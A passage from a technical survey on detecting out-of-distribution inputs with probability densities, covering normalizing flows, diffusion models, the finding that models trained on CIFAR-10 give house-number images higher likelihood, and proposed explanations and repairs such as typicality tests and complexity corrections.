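If foreign inputs are spread evenly, p_foreign(x) is a constant c and the ratio is c / p_familiar(x). Ranking inputs from low to high density then gives the same order as the best possible score. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use this argument to show that the density gives the highest achievable AUROC under Bishop's assumption. Like Sun and colleagues' proof for nearest-neighbour distance, their proof does not cover foreign inputs that resemble familiar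 ones, which even a perfectly learned density will miss.

An input's density depends on the scale used to measure it. Suppose a waiting time x has density e^(−x), which is 0.61 at x = 0.5 and 0.37 at x = 1. If we record ln x instead, the density becomes x·e^(−x), which is 0.30 and 0.37 at the same two times. The shorter wait now looks more unusual, although the waits are the same. A density gives a probability only when integrated over a region. Anyone who builds a density detector therefore has to choose the space in which to measure density, such as pixels or features.

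### From bell curves to normalizing flows

The simplest density is a single Gaussian. Its logarithm is a constant minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance, so a Mahalanobis detector with one mean is already a density detector. A *Gaussian mixture* adds up several bell-shaped clouds:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, S₁) + … + w_K N(x; μ_K, S_K)

Each cloud has its own mean μ and covariance matrix S, and the weights w sum to 1. A *kernel density* puts a small bump of width h on every one of the n training points and averages them:

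p(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ N(x; xᵢ, h²I)

Christensen and colleagues used the same construction to draw an operating envelope from recorded flights. If the bumps are too narrow, new inputs that resemble the data fall into the gaps between them, and if they are too wide, the density covers real gaps in the data. Choosing the width becomes harder with more dimensions, and even a small colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

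*Normalizing flows* use neural networks to fit more complicated densities. A flow is an invertible function f that turns each input x into a vector z of the same length. Training adjusts f so that the vectors from the training data look like draws from a standard Gaussian, whose density p_z is easy to calculate. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the input:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det(∂f/∂x)|

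The first term, the *latent term*, measures the Gaussian density at z. The second, the *volume term*, corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes the space around x. For example, if the training data are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the flow can learn f(x) = x/2. The standard Gaussian has density 0.40 at zero, and f halves every length, so the density of x at zero is 0.40 × ½ = 0.20.

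Computing the determinant of a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix for every image would take too long. Many flows avoid this with *coupling layers*, which split the input's numbers into two halves. One half passes through unchanged, and a network uses it to compute a scale and a shift for each number in the other half. The volume term is the sum of the logarithms of the scales. Stacking many such layers, and mixing the numbers between layers, produces a flexible function that is still invertible.

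Researchers have also commonly used two other kinds of generative model. An *autoregressive* model, such as PixelCNN, predicts each number in an image from the ones before it and multiplies the conditional probabilities. A *variational autoencoder* compresses an image into a short code, reconstructs the image from it, and gives only a lower bound on log p(x).

Researchers usually report the likelihood of an image in *bits per dimension*:

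BPD(x) = −log₂ p(x) / D

D is the number of values in the image, and lower scores mean more likely images. If each value is a whole number from 0 to 255, a model that treats all 256 as equally likely scores exactly 8 bits per dimension. Because the formula divides by D, small differences in the score can correspond to enormous differences in likelihood.

### House numbers that look more likely than the training data

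Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested whether these likelihoods could detect foreign images. They trained Glow, a flow with coupling layers, on CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles, and used the house numbers in SVHN as the foreign images. They trained another Glow on FashionMNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing, and used the handwritten digits in MNIST as the foreign images.

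| Flow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN, test | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, test | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST, test | 1.833 |

In both cases, the model assigned higher likelihoods to the foreign images than to the familiar ones, including the images used for training. The gap between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 test images is 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits per image over 3,072 dimensions. The density at a typical house-number image is therefore about 10^994 times the density at a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. The gap for the clothing flow is about 880 bits per image. A detector that flagged low-likelihood inputs would accept the house numbers more readily than the kind of photographs it was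 built for.

Poor training can't easily explain this. Nalisnick and colleagues used a version of Glow small enough to fit on one graphics processor, but its score of 3.46 on CIFAR-10 was close to the original's 3.35. The model also scored training and test images similarly, which suggests that it had not simply memorised its training set.

### Checks on the 2018 result

A few extreme images can distort an average, so Nalisnick and colleagues also plotted histograms of the likelihoods. These showed that the whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher values. SVHN was also more likely than the training images under a flow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Under a flow trained on ImageNet, SVHN was far more likely than the ImageNet images, and CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were modestly more likely.

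The effect also appeared in real NVP, a flow that predates Glow, and in PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder on both of the original pairs of datasets.

The problem disappeared when the team swapped the datasets. A flow trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 images lower likelihoods than SVHN images, and a flow trained on MNIST gave images of clothing lower likelihoods than digits. An auditor who ran only these two tests would conclude that the detector worked. Tests with random noise would be just as reassuring, because the CIFAR-10 flow gave noise a very low likelihood (15.8 bits per dimension). But it gave a plain grey image a much higher likelihood (0.589 bits per dimension) than any of the datasets in the table. A blank frame from a failed camera could therefore receive a higher likelihood than any real photograph.

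The flow trained on SVHN gave SVHN test images 2.057 bits per dimension, compared with 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 flow. Training on house numbers made the test images more likely, but they already had a high likelihood under the CIFAR-10 flow, which was not trained on any house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues split the high likelihoods into their two terms to find where they came from. The latent term was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, which is mostly what a detector would need. But the volume term was so much higher for SVHN that the total likelihood was higher too. This made the volume term seem the likely cause, especially because flows are trained to make it large.

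They tested this by training a *constant-volume* version of Glow, whose coupling layers could shift numbers but not scale them. The volume term in this flow is the same for every input, so it cannot affect the ranking. The model still gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on. Removing the volume term's influence therefore doesn't solve the problem, even though that term accounts arithmetically for the gap in the ordinary flow.

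SVHN scored better throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models with different random starting points left the gap almost unchanged. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) attributes the failure to flows learning correlations between nearby pixels instead of what an image shows. The next section discusses this and other explanations.

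### Diffusion models, speech and tables

Image generators have improved greatly since 2018, mainly through *diffusion models*, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. They give a lower bound on the likelihood, or a close estimate of the exact value if we treat the gradual change from noise to image as a *continuous flow*. Cao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the formula as

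log p(x) = log p_noise(x₀) − ∫₀¹ Tr(J(t)) dt

where x₀ is the noise reached by running the process backwards from x, and Tr(J(t)) is the rate at which the flow expands the space around the moving point at time t. The two parts play the same roles as the latent and volume terms.

Likelihood scoring still failed with a model that generates better images. Heng, Thiery and Soh (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model*, trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 and used its likelihood bound to detect SVHN. The AUROC was 0.091, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the score would give 0.909 on this pair, but if the diffusion model gives noise a low likelihood, as Glow does, the reversed detector would treat pure noise as familiar. A developer also cannot know in advance which kind of foreign input will arrive, and so cannot choose the score's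 direction to suit it.

In *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024) found the same failure in flows and diffusion models across many pairs of datasets. They also found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST gave higher likelihoods to MNIST digits than to the images it generated, even though those images looked like clothing and never like digits. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024), a search for the most likely images under diffusion models found blurry pictures and cartoons, although the training data contained no cartoons.

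Cao and colleagues found the same failure outside still images, in continuous flows for speech synthesis that they were using to detect mispronounced sounds. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) reports that the problem is rare in tabular data, so a density fitted to named operating conditions such as speed and visibility may be less prone to it.

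Some densities on pixels do separate the original pairs. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) fitted a single Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to the raw pixels of CIFAR-10 and used it to detect SVHN with an AUROC of 1.0. Two *masked autoregressive flows*, in which the scale and shift of each number can depend on all the earlier numbers, also reached an AUROC of 1.0.

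The results on FashionMNIST were less reassuring. The table gives each model's average log-likelihood on familiar test images and its AUROC for detecting MNIST digits.

| Density fitted to FashionMNIST pixels | Log-likelihood of familiar test images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single Gaussian | 294 | 0.87 |
| Small masked autoregressive flow | 613 | 0.92 |
| Large masked autoregressive flow | 1,749 | 0.74 |
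| Block neural autoregressive flow | 1,906 | 0.50 |

The model that fitted the familiar images best detected foreign ones no better than chance. It is therefore hard to choose a density model over pixels without foreign data, because selecting by the usual measure of fit can give a poor detector.

### Densities fitted to features

Another option is to pass each input through an encoder and fit the density to the feature vectors. *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues, 2025) compares this with fitting the density to pixels, using diffusion models. A model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels again gave SVHN a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10, but one trained on features from a CIFAR-10 classifier gave SVHN a lower likelihood, as a detector needs. Järve and colleagues, who also used a CIFAR-10 classifier's features,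 report an AUROC of 0.93 for SVHN, against the 0.09 that Heng and colleagues found with pixels. That gap is too large to dismiss, although the models also differ in other ways.

Ding and colleagues then tested larger encoders, with ImageNet as the familiar data and four sets of foreign images. They compared a density fitted without class labels, a density that uses the classifier's predicted class, and two distance scores. The table gives the average AUROC. A dash means the score was unavailable because the encoder had no classifier.

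| Encoder | Density | Density with class | k-nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.952 | 0.964 | 0.925 | 0.960 |
| Swin | 0.916 | 0.920 | 0.922 | 0.922 |
| ResNet-50d | 0.832 | 0.841 | 0.897 | 0.883 |
| BiT | 0.817 | 0.828 | 0.852 | 0.866 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | – | 0.931 | – |
| MAE | 0.638 | – | 0.666 | – |

With ViT, the density that used the predicted class had the highest average of all the methods tested, but it beat Mahalanobis distance by only 0.004. With the convolutional encoders, ResNet-50d and BiT, both distance scores did better. The choice of encoder made far more difference than the choice of score. The ViT had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so its high scores are subject to Li and colleagues' warning about encoders that have already seen supposedly foreign classes.

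Fitting the generative model to features doesn't always remove the original failure. With features from MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden parts of images, the AUROC for iNaturalist's images of plants and animals was 0.41, so those images tended to receive higher probability than the familiar ones. Nearest-neighbour distance scored 0.48 on the same test, which suggests that the features themselves were a poor basis for detection.

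Ding and colleagues found similar results in a medical test, in which they fitted a density to patches of healthy tissue and treated patches containing tumours as foreign. The AUROC was 0.89 with Uni, an encoder trained on tissue images, but 0.61 with DINO, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs. Even with Uni, a threshold that accepted 95% of the healthy patches also accepted 45% of the tumour patches.

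Järve and colleagues compared probability densities on the features of ResNet-18. They grouped foreign datasets into "near" and "far" according to whether they resemble the familiar images.

| Score on ResNet-18 features | CIFAR-10: near / far | CIFAR-100: near / far | ImageNet-200: near / far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 0.60 / 0.61 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.51 / 0.51 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.64 / 0.75 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
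| Single Gaussian, no correlations | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.70 / 0.67 | 0.71 / 0.77 |
| Diffusion model | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.52 / 0.64 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 0.91 / 0.93 | 0.80 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

The diffusion model was clearly the best density model on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-200, it performed close to chance on near images, and a single Gaussian beat it. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small or needed more training. Nearest-neighbour distance did better than every density model in all six columns and doesn't require fitting a generative model.

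Scoring inputs by the latent term alone raised the diffusion model's AUROC on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200 but slightly lowered it on CIFAR-100. The improvement fits with Nalisnick's finding that the latent term correctly gave lower values to SVHN, which was outside the training data.

On CIFAR-100, the likelihoods of familiar test images also differed from those of the training images, probably because the density model had overfitted. A threshold based on training likelihoods could raise too many false alarms, so engineers need to set it using familiar inputs that were left out of the density model's training data.

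Ding and colleagues trained diffusion models with different settings on DINOv2 features and found that models that fit familiar data better, as measured by fewer bits per dimension, also detected foreign images better. Just and Ghosal found the opposite with pixels. Ding and colleagues' result comes from a single encoder, but if it holds for others, engineers could tune a density in feature space by its fit to familiar data, without any examples of foreign inputs.

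A feature density takes a moderate amount of compute. Ding and colleagues trained theirs in about 12 minutes on one graphics card and could score 1,500 feature vectors per second. Järve and colleagues needed about 200 minutes for each CIFAR dataset and 1,130 minutes for ImageNet-200 on an older card, while their single Gaussian took less than a minute on a laptop processor. For most builders, a Gaussian or nearest-neighbour score is the sensible starting point, and a diffusion model is worth using only if it outperforms that score on their own encoder.

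### Density detectors in 2025 and 2026

Raw pixel likelihood remains a poor choice for images. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes the likelihood of deep generative models as an unreliable indicator, and *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) is one of several recent attempts to fix this. Current applications more often fit a density to features or chosen measurements.

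*SAFe* (2026) uses flows to find unknown objects in street scenes. It fits the flows to features from a large pretrained encoder, with a separate Gaussian for each known class, such as road or car. Because it scores small patches rather than whole frames, it can locate the object that triggered the alarm.

Physicists use flows to look for unusual particle collisions at the Large Hadron Collider. The flow in *Knowledge Distillation of a Normalising Flow for Real-Time Anomaly Detection* (2026) has eight coupling layers and takes 57 measurements of each collision as input. It learns the density of collisions that known physics can explain, then serves as a teacher for a model meant to run in real time. In *Learning What's Real* (2026), astronomers fitted a flow to features of about 80,000 galaxy images and listed the least likely galaxies as candidates for closer study. A search like this can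 tolerate many false alarms because it only has to put interesting cases near the top of a list, whereas a safety detector has to decide on every input.

None of these detectors takes the deployed model's answer into account. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) includes the answer in the density. In one experiment, a classifier and a diffusion model were trained on CIFAR-10 with trucks held out. The diffusion model then estimated the likelihood of each image together with the classifier's predicted label. When the classifier was confidently wrong, as it was on one of the trucks, the likelihood was much lower than for confident correct answers. The evidence for this pattern is a few example images, but the approach targets the model's scope more directly than a density of the input alone.

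## Why generative models rate foreign data as more likely, and what repairs achieve

A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gives images of house numbers a higher likelihood than its own training images, yet it never generates anything like them. An explanation has to account for both facts. Researchers have proposed several explanations since 2018, most of which suggest a repair, usually a different score computed from the same model. Some repairs do well on the best-known problem pairs of datasets, but they also need to work when those pairs are reversed, where plain likelihood already separates familiar from foreign images.

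### High density, little probability

The probability of a small region is its density multiplied by its volume, and in high dimensions the volume can matter more. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. Its density is highest at the origin and falls with distance r in proportion to e^(−r²/2), while the volume of a thin shell at distance r grows in proportion to r^3071. The shell's probability is proportional to their product, which peaks at a radius of about 55, and nearly all samples lie within 3 units of that radius. The log density at that radius is about 1,536 nats (units of natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits each) lower than at the origin. A detector that accepts every high-density input would accept the origin, although the Gaussian practically never produces a point near it.

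Spread over 3,072 dimensions, 1,536 nats is 0.72 bits per dimension. The log-likelihood gap between house-number images and CIFAR-10 test images was of the same order of magnitude, at 1.075 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, suggested that house numbers lie in a region of this kind. They proposed accepting inputs whose likelihood is close to the average, and raising an alarm when it is unusually low or unusually high. For a batch of M inputs, the test accepts the batch if

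| −(1/M) Σ log p(x_m) − H | ≤ ε

where H is the entropy, the average of −log p over the distribution. Inputs that pass belong to the *typical set*. For a single input and a standard Gaussian in d dimensions, the condition becomes ½|d − ‖x‖²| ≤ ε, which describes a shell around radius √d.

Nobody can calculate H exactly for a neural network, so Nalisnick and colleagues estimated it by averaging −log p over the training images. To set ε, they drew many batches from held-out familiar images and chose the value at which 99% of those batches passed the test. The table shows the share of foreign batches that the test caught with Glow. The test raised false alarms on 1–2% of familiar batches.

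| Familiar data | Foreign data | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

Larger batches help because the scatter of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. A system that must judge each image separately gets no such benefit. Consecutive frames from a landing camera could form a batch, but they resemble one another much more than independent draws do, so a threshold based on independent draws would not give the intended false-alarm rate. A newer test also judges batches rather than single inputs. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, compare likelihoods from many parts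 of a model instead of one total, and their test beat the typicality test on tables and MNIST digits.

The typicality test fails when foreign and familiar images have similar likelihoods. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it detected 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size reported. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it detected about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even with 150 images in each. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the CIFAR images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than held-out faces did, so no threshold could have rejected the CIFAR images and kept the faces.

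The typicality test can also make detection worse. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* compares several scores using a residual flow, a type of flow without coupling layers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the typicality test raised the AUROC for SVHN from 0.03 to 0.89 but lowered it for CelebA faces from 0.63 to 0.36.

Whether a point counts as typical depends on the quantity measured. Li and colleagues point out that the coordinates of a sample from a high-dimensional Gaussian average out to nearly zero, so the origin looks typical by that measure. Conversely, the likelihood test accepts the point (1, 1, …, 1) because it lies exactly √3,072 from the origin, but its average coordinate is about 55 standard deviations from zero.

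### Foreign images with less variance

In their 2018 paper, Nalisnick and colleagues explained the effect by how widely each dataset spreads around its mean. The log density of a one-dimensional standard Gaussian is a constant minus x²/2, so data with mean 0 and variance v score v/2 nats below the peak on average. Training data with a variance of 1 score 0.5 nats below the peak, while foreign data with a variance of 0.25 score only 0.125 nats below it, so the foreign data look more likely.

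For a general model, they approximated log p by a quadratic around a mean shared by both datasets. The average log-likelihood of the foreign data then exceeds that of the familiar data by about

½ Tr[C (S_foreign − S_familiar)]

where C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and the S matrices are the covariances of the two datasets. In a constant-volume flow with a Gaussian latent distribution, log p curves downwards whatever weights the network has learned, so the sign depends only on the variances. Summed over pixel positions, the variances in the three colour channels are 49.6, 52.7 and 53.6 for SVHN, and 61.9, 59.2 and 68.1 for CIFAR-10. The means are similar enough for the approximation to be reasonable. SVHN therefore gets the higher likelihood.

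This explains why the effect disappears when the datasets are swapped and why averaging five models did not help. It also predicts that reducing an image's contrast should make it more likely. Nalisnick and colleagues confirmed this by moving the pixels of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images towards mid-grey, which raised the likelihood of both. The calculation is still crude because its quadratic approximation is accurate only near the mean. The result about arbitrary weights also doesn't cover flows whose layers scale as well as shift.

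### Entropy and the correction for complexity

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give an explanation that does not need the quadratic. Let Q be the foreign source, with density q. Writing log p as log q − log(q/p) and averaging over Q gives

average of log p over Q = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from Q and is zero for a perfect match. H(Q) is the entropy of the foreign source, which is low when its images are simple or similar to one another. A source can match the model badly and still get a high average likelihood if its entropy is low enough. In the Gaussian example, the foreign data's lower entropy raises its average log-likelihood by 0.693 nats and the mismatch lowers it by 0.318. The difference is 0.375, the same advantage as before, even though the model fits its training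 data perfectly.

This result concerns averages, but if the average gap is large relative to its spread, the foreign image scores higher in nearly every pair of foreign and familiar images. For example, if the foreign log-likelihood minus the familiar one averages ten times its standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that the foreign image scores higher at least 99% of the time.

A reference model r can cancel the entropy. If the detector scores each input by log p(x) − log r(x), the average over Q becomes KL(Q‖r) − KL(Q‖p), and H(Q) drops out. Relative Mahalanobis distance uses a similar subtraction. As Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem describe the main versions, Ren and co-workers (2019) trained the reference on randomly perturbed copies of the training data, and Schirrmeister's team trained it on millions of unrelated images. Serrà's team used an ordinary image compressor such as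 PNG, which requires no training. Its file length in bits, L(x), takes the place of −log₂ r(x), so the score becomes

−log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose a flow needs 10,000 bits to encode a photograph and 7,000 to encode a house number, while a compressor needs 14,000 and 9,000. Subtracting the compressor's count from the flow's gives scores of −4,000 for the photograph and −2,000 for the house number. The higher score now correctly marks the house number as more unusual.

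Kamkari and colleagues tested both repairs with the same flows and included the reversed pairs. The table gives the AUROC.

| Familiar data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Complexity correction | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.299 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.666 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.396 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.302 |
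| SVHN | CelebA | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.099 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.944 |

The complexity correction fixed the two best-known failures but worsened detection on the reversed pairs, in which the familiar and foreign datasets swap roles. When the familiar data are simple, foreign photographs get low likelihoods partly because they are complex, and the correction removes that effect. Kamkari and colleagues note that researchers often leave the reversed pairs out of comparisons because they seem easy.

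In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, the corrections harmed detection on different dataset pairs when the model was a residual flow. The complexity correction barely changed the AUROC for SVHN against CIFAR-10 (0.997 before, 0.991 after). For MNIST against FashionMNIST, it reduced the AUROC from 0.98 to 0.34, and the likelihood ratio reduced it to 0.09. An engineer therefore can't look up which foreign data a correction will miss. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) also found foreign datasets on which methods trained with perturbed inputs fail.

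### Patterns that most images share

Kirichenko and colleagues traced the failure to correlations between nearby pixels. Nearby pixels have similar values in almost any picture, so a coupling layer can predict many of them from their neighbours without learning what the picture shows, and the same predictions work on images of house numbers.

A simple example shows how this can make unfamiliar images more likely. Suppose a model predicts each value from its neighbour, with Gaussian errors whose standard deviation is 10 grey levels, because that fits the training photographs. Each training value then scores on average 0.5 nats below the maximum. In a smoother foreign image with typical errors of 3 grey levels, each value scores only 0.045 nats below it. Over 3,072 values, the smoother image scores about 1,400 nats higher. The measured advantage of house numbers under Glow was about 2,300 nats.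 This is the same mechanism as in the variance explanation, applied to the differences between neighbouring pixels.

Kirichenko and colleagues' repair changed which values the coupling layers receive, so that copying from neighbours is no longer enough. This made the flow rely more on the content of the images and improved detection.

Coupling layers can't fully explain why flows rate foreign data as more likely. The residual flow has none, yet its AUROC for detecting SVHN after training on CIFAR-10 was only 0.03. For detecting MNIST after training on FashionMNIST, however, its AUROC was 0.88, compared with 0.07 for the flow that Kamkari and colleagues used, so the architecture does affect the result for some pairs of datasets.

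Generic patterns also seem to cause detection errors in diffusion models. Li and colleagues tested the Diffusion Transformer, which learned to generate 256 × 256 images from ImageNet, and scored inputs by its training loss. This score detected iNaturalist images reasonably well but failed badly on textures. When they added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed the originals accurately despite never having trained on them.

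### Simple data as a thin spike

Kamkari and colleagues explain how a model can give house numbers a high density and still never generate them. They use the *local intrinsic dimension* of the data, which is the number of independent directions in which a point can move and stay within the data. A circle drawn on a two-dimensional page has an intrinsic dimension of 1. Simple images tend to have fewer such directions than complex ones.

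Their example is a density in three dimensions made of two distant Gaussian clouds. The familiar cloud is a flat sheet, with standard deviations σ, σ and ε, where ε is tiny. The foreign cloud is a thin thread, with standard deviations ε, σ and ε, and holds only a share δ of the probability. A Gaussian's peak density is proportional to its weight divided by the product of its standard deviations, so

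(foreign peak) / (familiar peak) = δσ / ((1 − δ)ε)

With σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the foreign peak is about ten times higher, but only one sample in a thousand comes from the foreign cloud. If δ is one in a billion and ε is a tenth of that, the ratio is still about ten, but a foreign sample would almost never appear.

Low likelihood is therefore only one reason to reject an input. Kamkari and colleagues also reject inputs with a high likelihood and a low intrinsic dimension, because the model assigns almost no probability to the region around them. An input passes only if both values are above their thresholds.

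For a flow, the method estimates the image's intrinsic dimension from the matrix that describes how the image changes when each latent number changes slightly. The number of singular values above a cut-off is the number of directions in which the image can change appreciably. For a diffusion model, the method adds a little noise to the image many times and records the directions in which the model would move the noisy copies to remove the noise. These directions point away from the data, so subtracting their number from the total number of dimensions gives the intrinsic dimension. The method sets the cut-off using training images and their nearest neighbours.

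With flows, the two thresholds raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.073 to 0.951 for FashionMNIST against MNIST. With diffusion models, the AUROC rose from 0.064 to 0.944 on the first pair and from 0.240 to 0.912 on the second. Unlike the complexity correction, the method did not worsen detection on the reversed pairs. With CelebA faces as the foreign data for CIFAR-10, it reached only 0.655 with the flow and 0.648 with the diffusion model. A normalised autoencoder, which sacrifices image quality for better detection, reached 0.887 on that pair.

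The published AUROC somewhat overstates how easy the method is to use. Because the method has two thresholds rather than one, many combinations of settings give the same false-alarm rate. Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC from the best combination at each rate, which they can identify only because they have the foreign images. An operator would have to choose one combination in advance and might detect fewer foreign images.

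### Density depends on the coordinates

Each of these scores starts from a density, so its ranking of inputs can change when a measurement is recorded on a different scale, as happened when we took logarithms of the waiting times. For example, if a measurement x between 0 and 1 has density 2x, values near 0 have the lowest density, and a detector that flags the least likely 5% flags everything below about 0.22. If we record u = x² instead, the change of variables divides the density by 2x, so u has density 1 everywhere and no value is less likely than any other. If we record w = x⁴, the density becomes 1/(2x²), so the values near 0 that the detector originally flagged now have the highest density.

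Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that this is a general problem. Under weak conditions, replacing each coordinate by its cumulative probability, given the coordinates before it, turns any density into a uniform one without losing information. Every input then has the same density, and the typicality test passes every batch. They also show how to construct coordinates that give each point almost any chosen density. The argument assumes a perfect density model, so these results don't depend on estimation errors.

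The Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions shows how much the choice of coordinates can matter. If we describe it by a radius and a set of angles, its density is zero at the origin and, as a function of the radius, highest at about 55. A low-density alarm would therefore reject the origin in these coordinates but accept it in the original ones.

The result does not mean that density scores must fail in practice, because engineers don't usually choose coordinates to make a detector fail. But measuring density in pixels, or in the features of a particular encoder, involves an assumption about which differences matter, and Le Lan and Dinh want that assumption stated explicitly. The ratio of foreign to familiar density avoids the problem, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, but calculating the ratio requires a density for the foreign data.

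### What a detector must assume about foreign data

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, prove that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which foreign data are relevant. For any detector, a foreign source could produce only the inputs that the detector scores as least unusual, and the detector would do worse than guessing on that source. Any claim that a detector works therefore applies only to some class of foreign inputs, even if that class is unstated.

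A one-dimensional example from Li and colleagues shows how knowing the foreign data can improve detection. The familiar data, the foreign data and the model are all Gaussians with variance 1. The familiar data have mean 0, the foreign data have mean 2, and the model's mean μ is adjustable. Setting μ = 0 describes the familiar data perfectly but gives an AUROC of 0.86, because the model also rates large negative values of x as unlikely. Moving μ far to the left makes the model a useless description of the familiar data, but it then ranks inputs by how large x is, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. If the foreign mean were −2 instead, the same change would reduce the AUROC to 0.08, while μ = 0 would still give 0.86.

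The assumption also determines how much detail a density should capture. Li and colleagues imagine familiar images of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If half the images are dogs, an accurate model of breed frequencies rates each dog breed as 100 times less likely than each cat breed, and a low-density alarm would flag dogs. A model that only distinguishes dogs from cats would be better for detecting other animals, even though it describes the data less precisely.

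### Whether a better model would solve the problem

Some of these explanations are compatible. Low variance, low entropy and low intrinsic dimension are different ways to describe foreign data that take up little space, and a model can assign such data a high density without assigning them much probability. As Kamkari and colleagues note, learning from neighbouring pixels helps explain why the density is high around house numbers in particular. The dependence on coordinates also fits these explanations, since both volume and the entropy of continuous data change with the coordinates.

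Researchers disagree about whether the model's density is wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure to poor estimates. If the source of CIFAR-10 could never produce a house number, the true density of house-number images is zero, and any high value is a mistake. Under the typical-set explanation, the foreign inputs that the model rates highly can lie where the true density is also high. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) favor this explanation in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, and argue that a failed likelihood test need not mean that the model is badly calibrated. The entropy explanation also has a problem if the two sources share no images, because a perfect model would then give foreign images zero density, whatever their entropy. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem acknowledge this and accept that poor fit may be part of the cause.

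Kamkari and colleagues agree with Zhang's team that the two sources probably share no images, but they reject poor fit as the explanation, because foreign images also score higher than the model's own generated images. The disagreement is partly about what "fit" means. In the example of the sheet and the thread, giving 0.1% of the probability to the foreign thread lowers the average log-likelihood of the training data by only 0.001 nats. A change that small would hardly affect training, so a model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still assign far too high a likelihood to an image of a house number.

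Improving a model's fit to familiar data may not improve detection, and Li and colleagues found cases in which it made detection worse. They replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made the familiar data less likely under the model. They also trained real NVP flows of different sizes on CelebA and used them to detect CIFAR-10. The flows with the worst fit detected it poorly, but beyond a certain point, AUROC fell as fit improved.

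Ding and colleagues' diffusion models on DINOv2 features had shown the opposite pattern. The two teams used different encoders, densities and foreign data, so either pattern could hold for a new system. Until someone can predict which pattern will hold, a good fit to familiar data is not enough to justify choosing a density for a detector.

### Adding noise according to similarity

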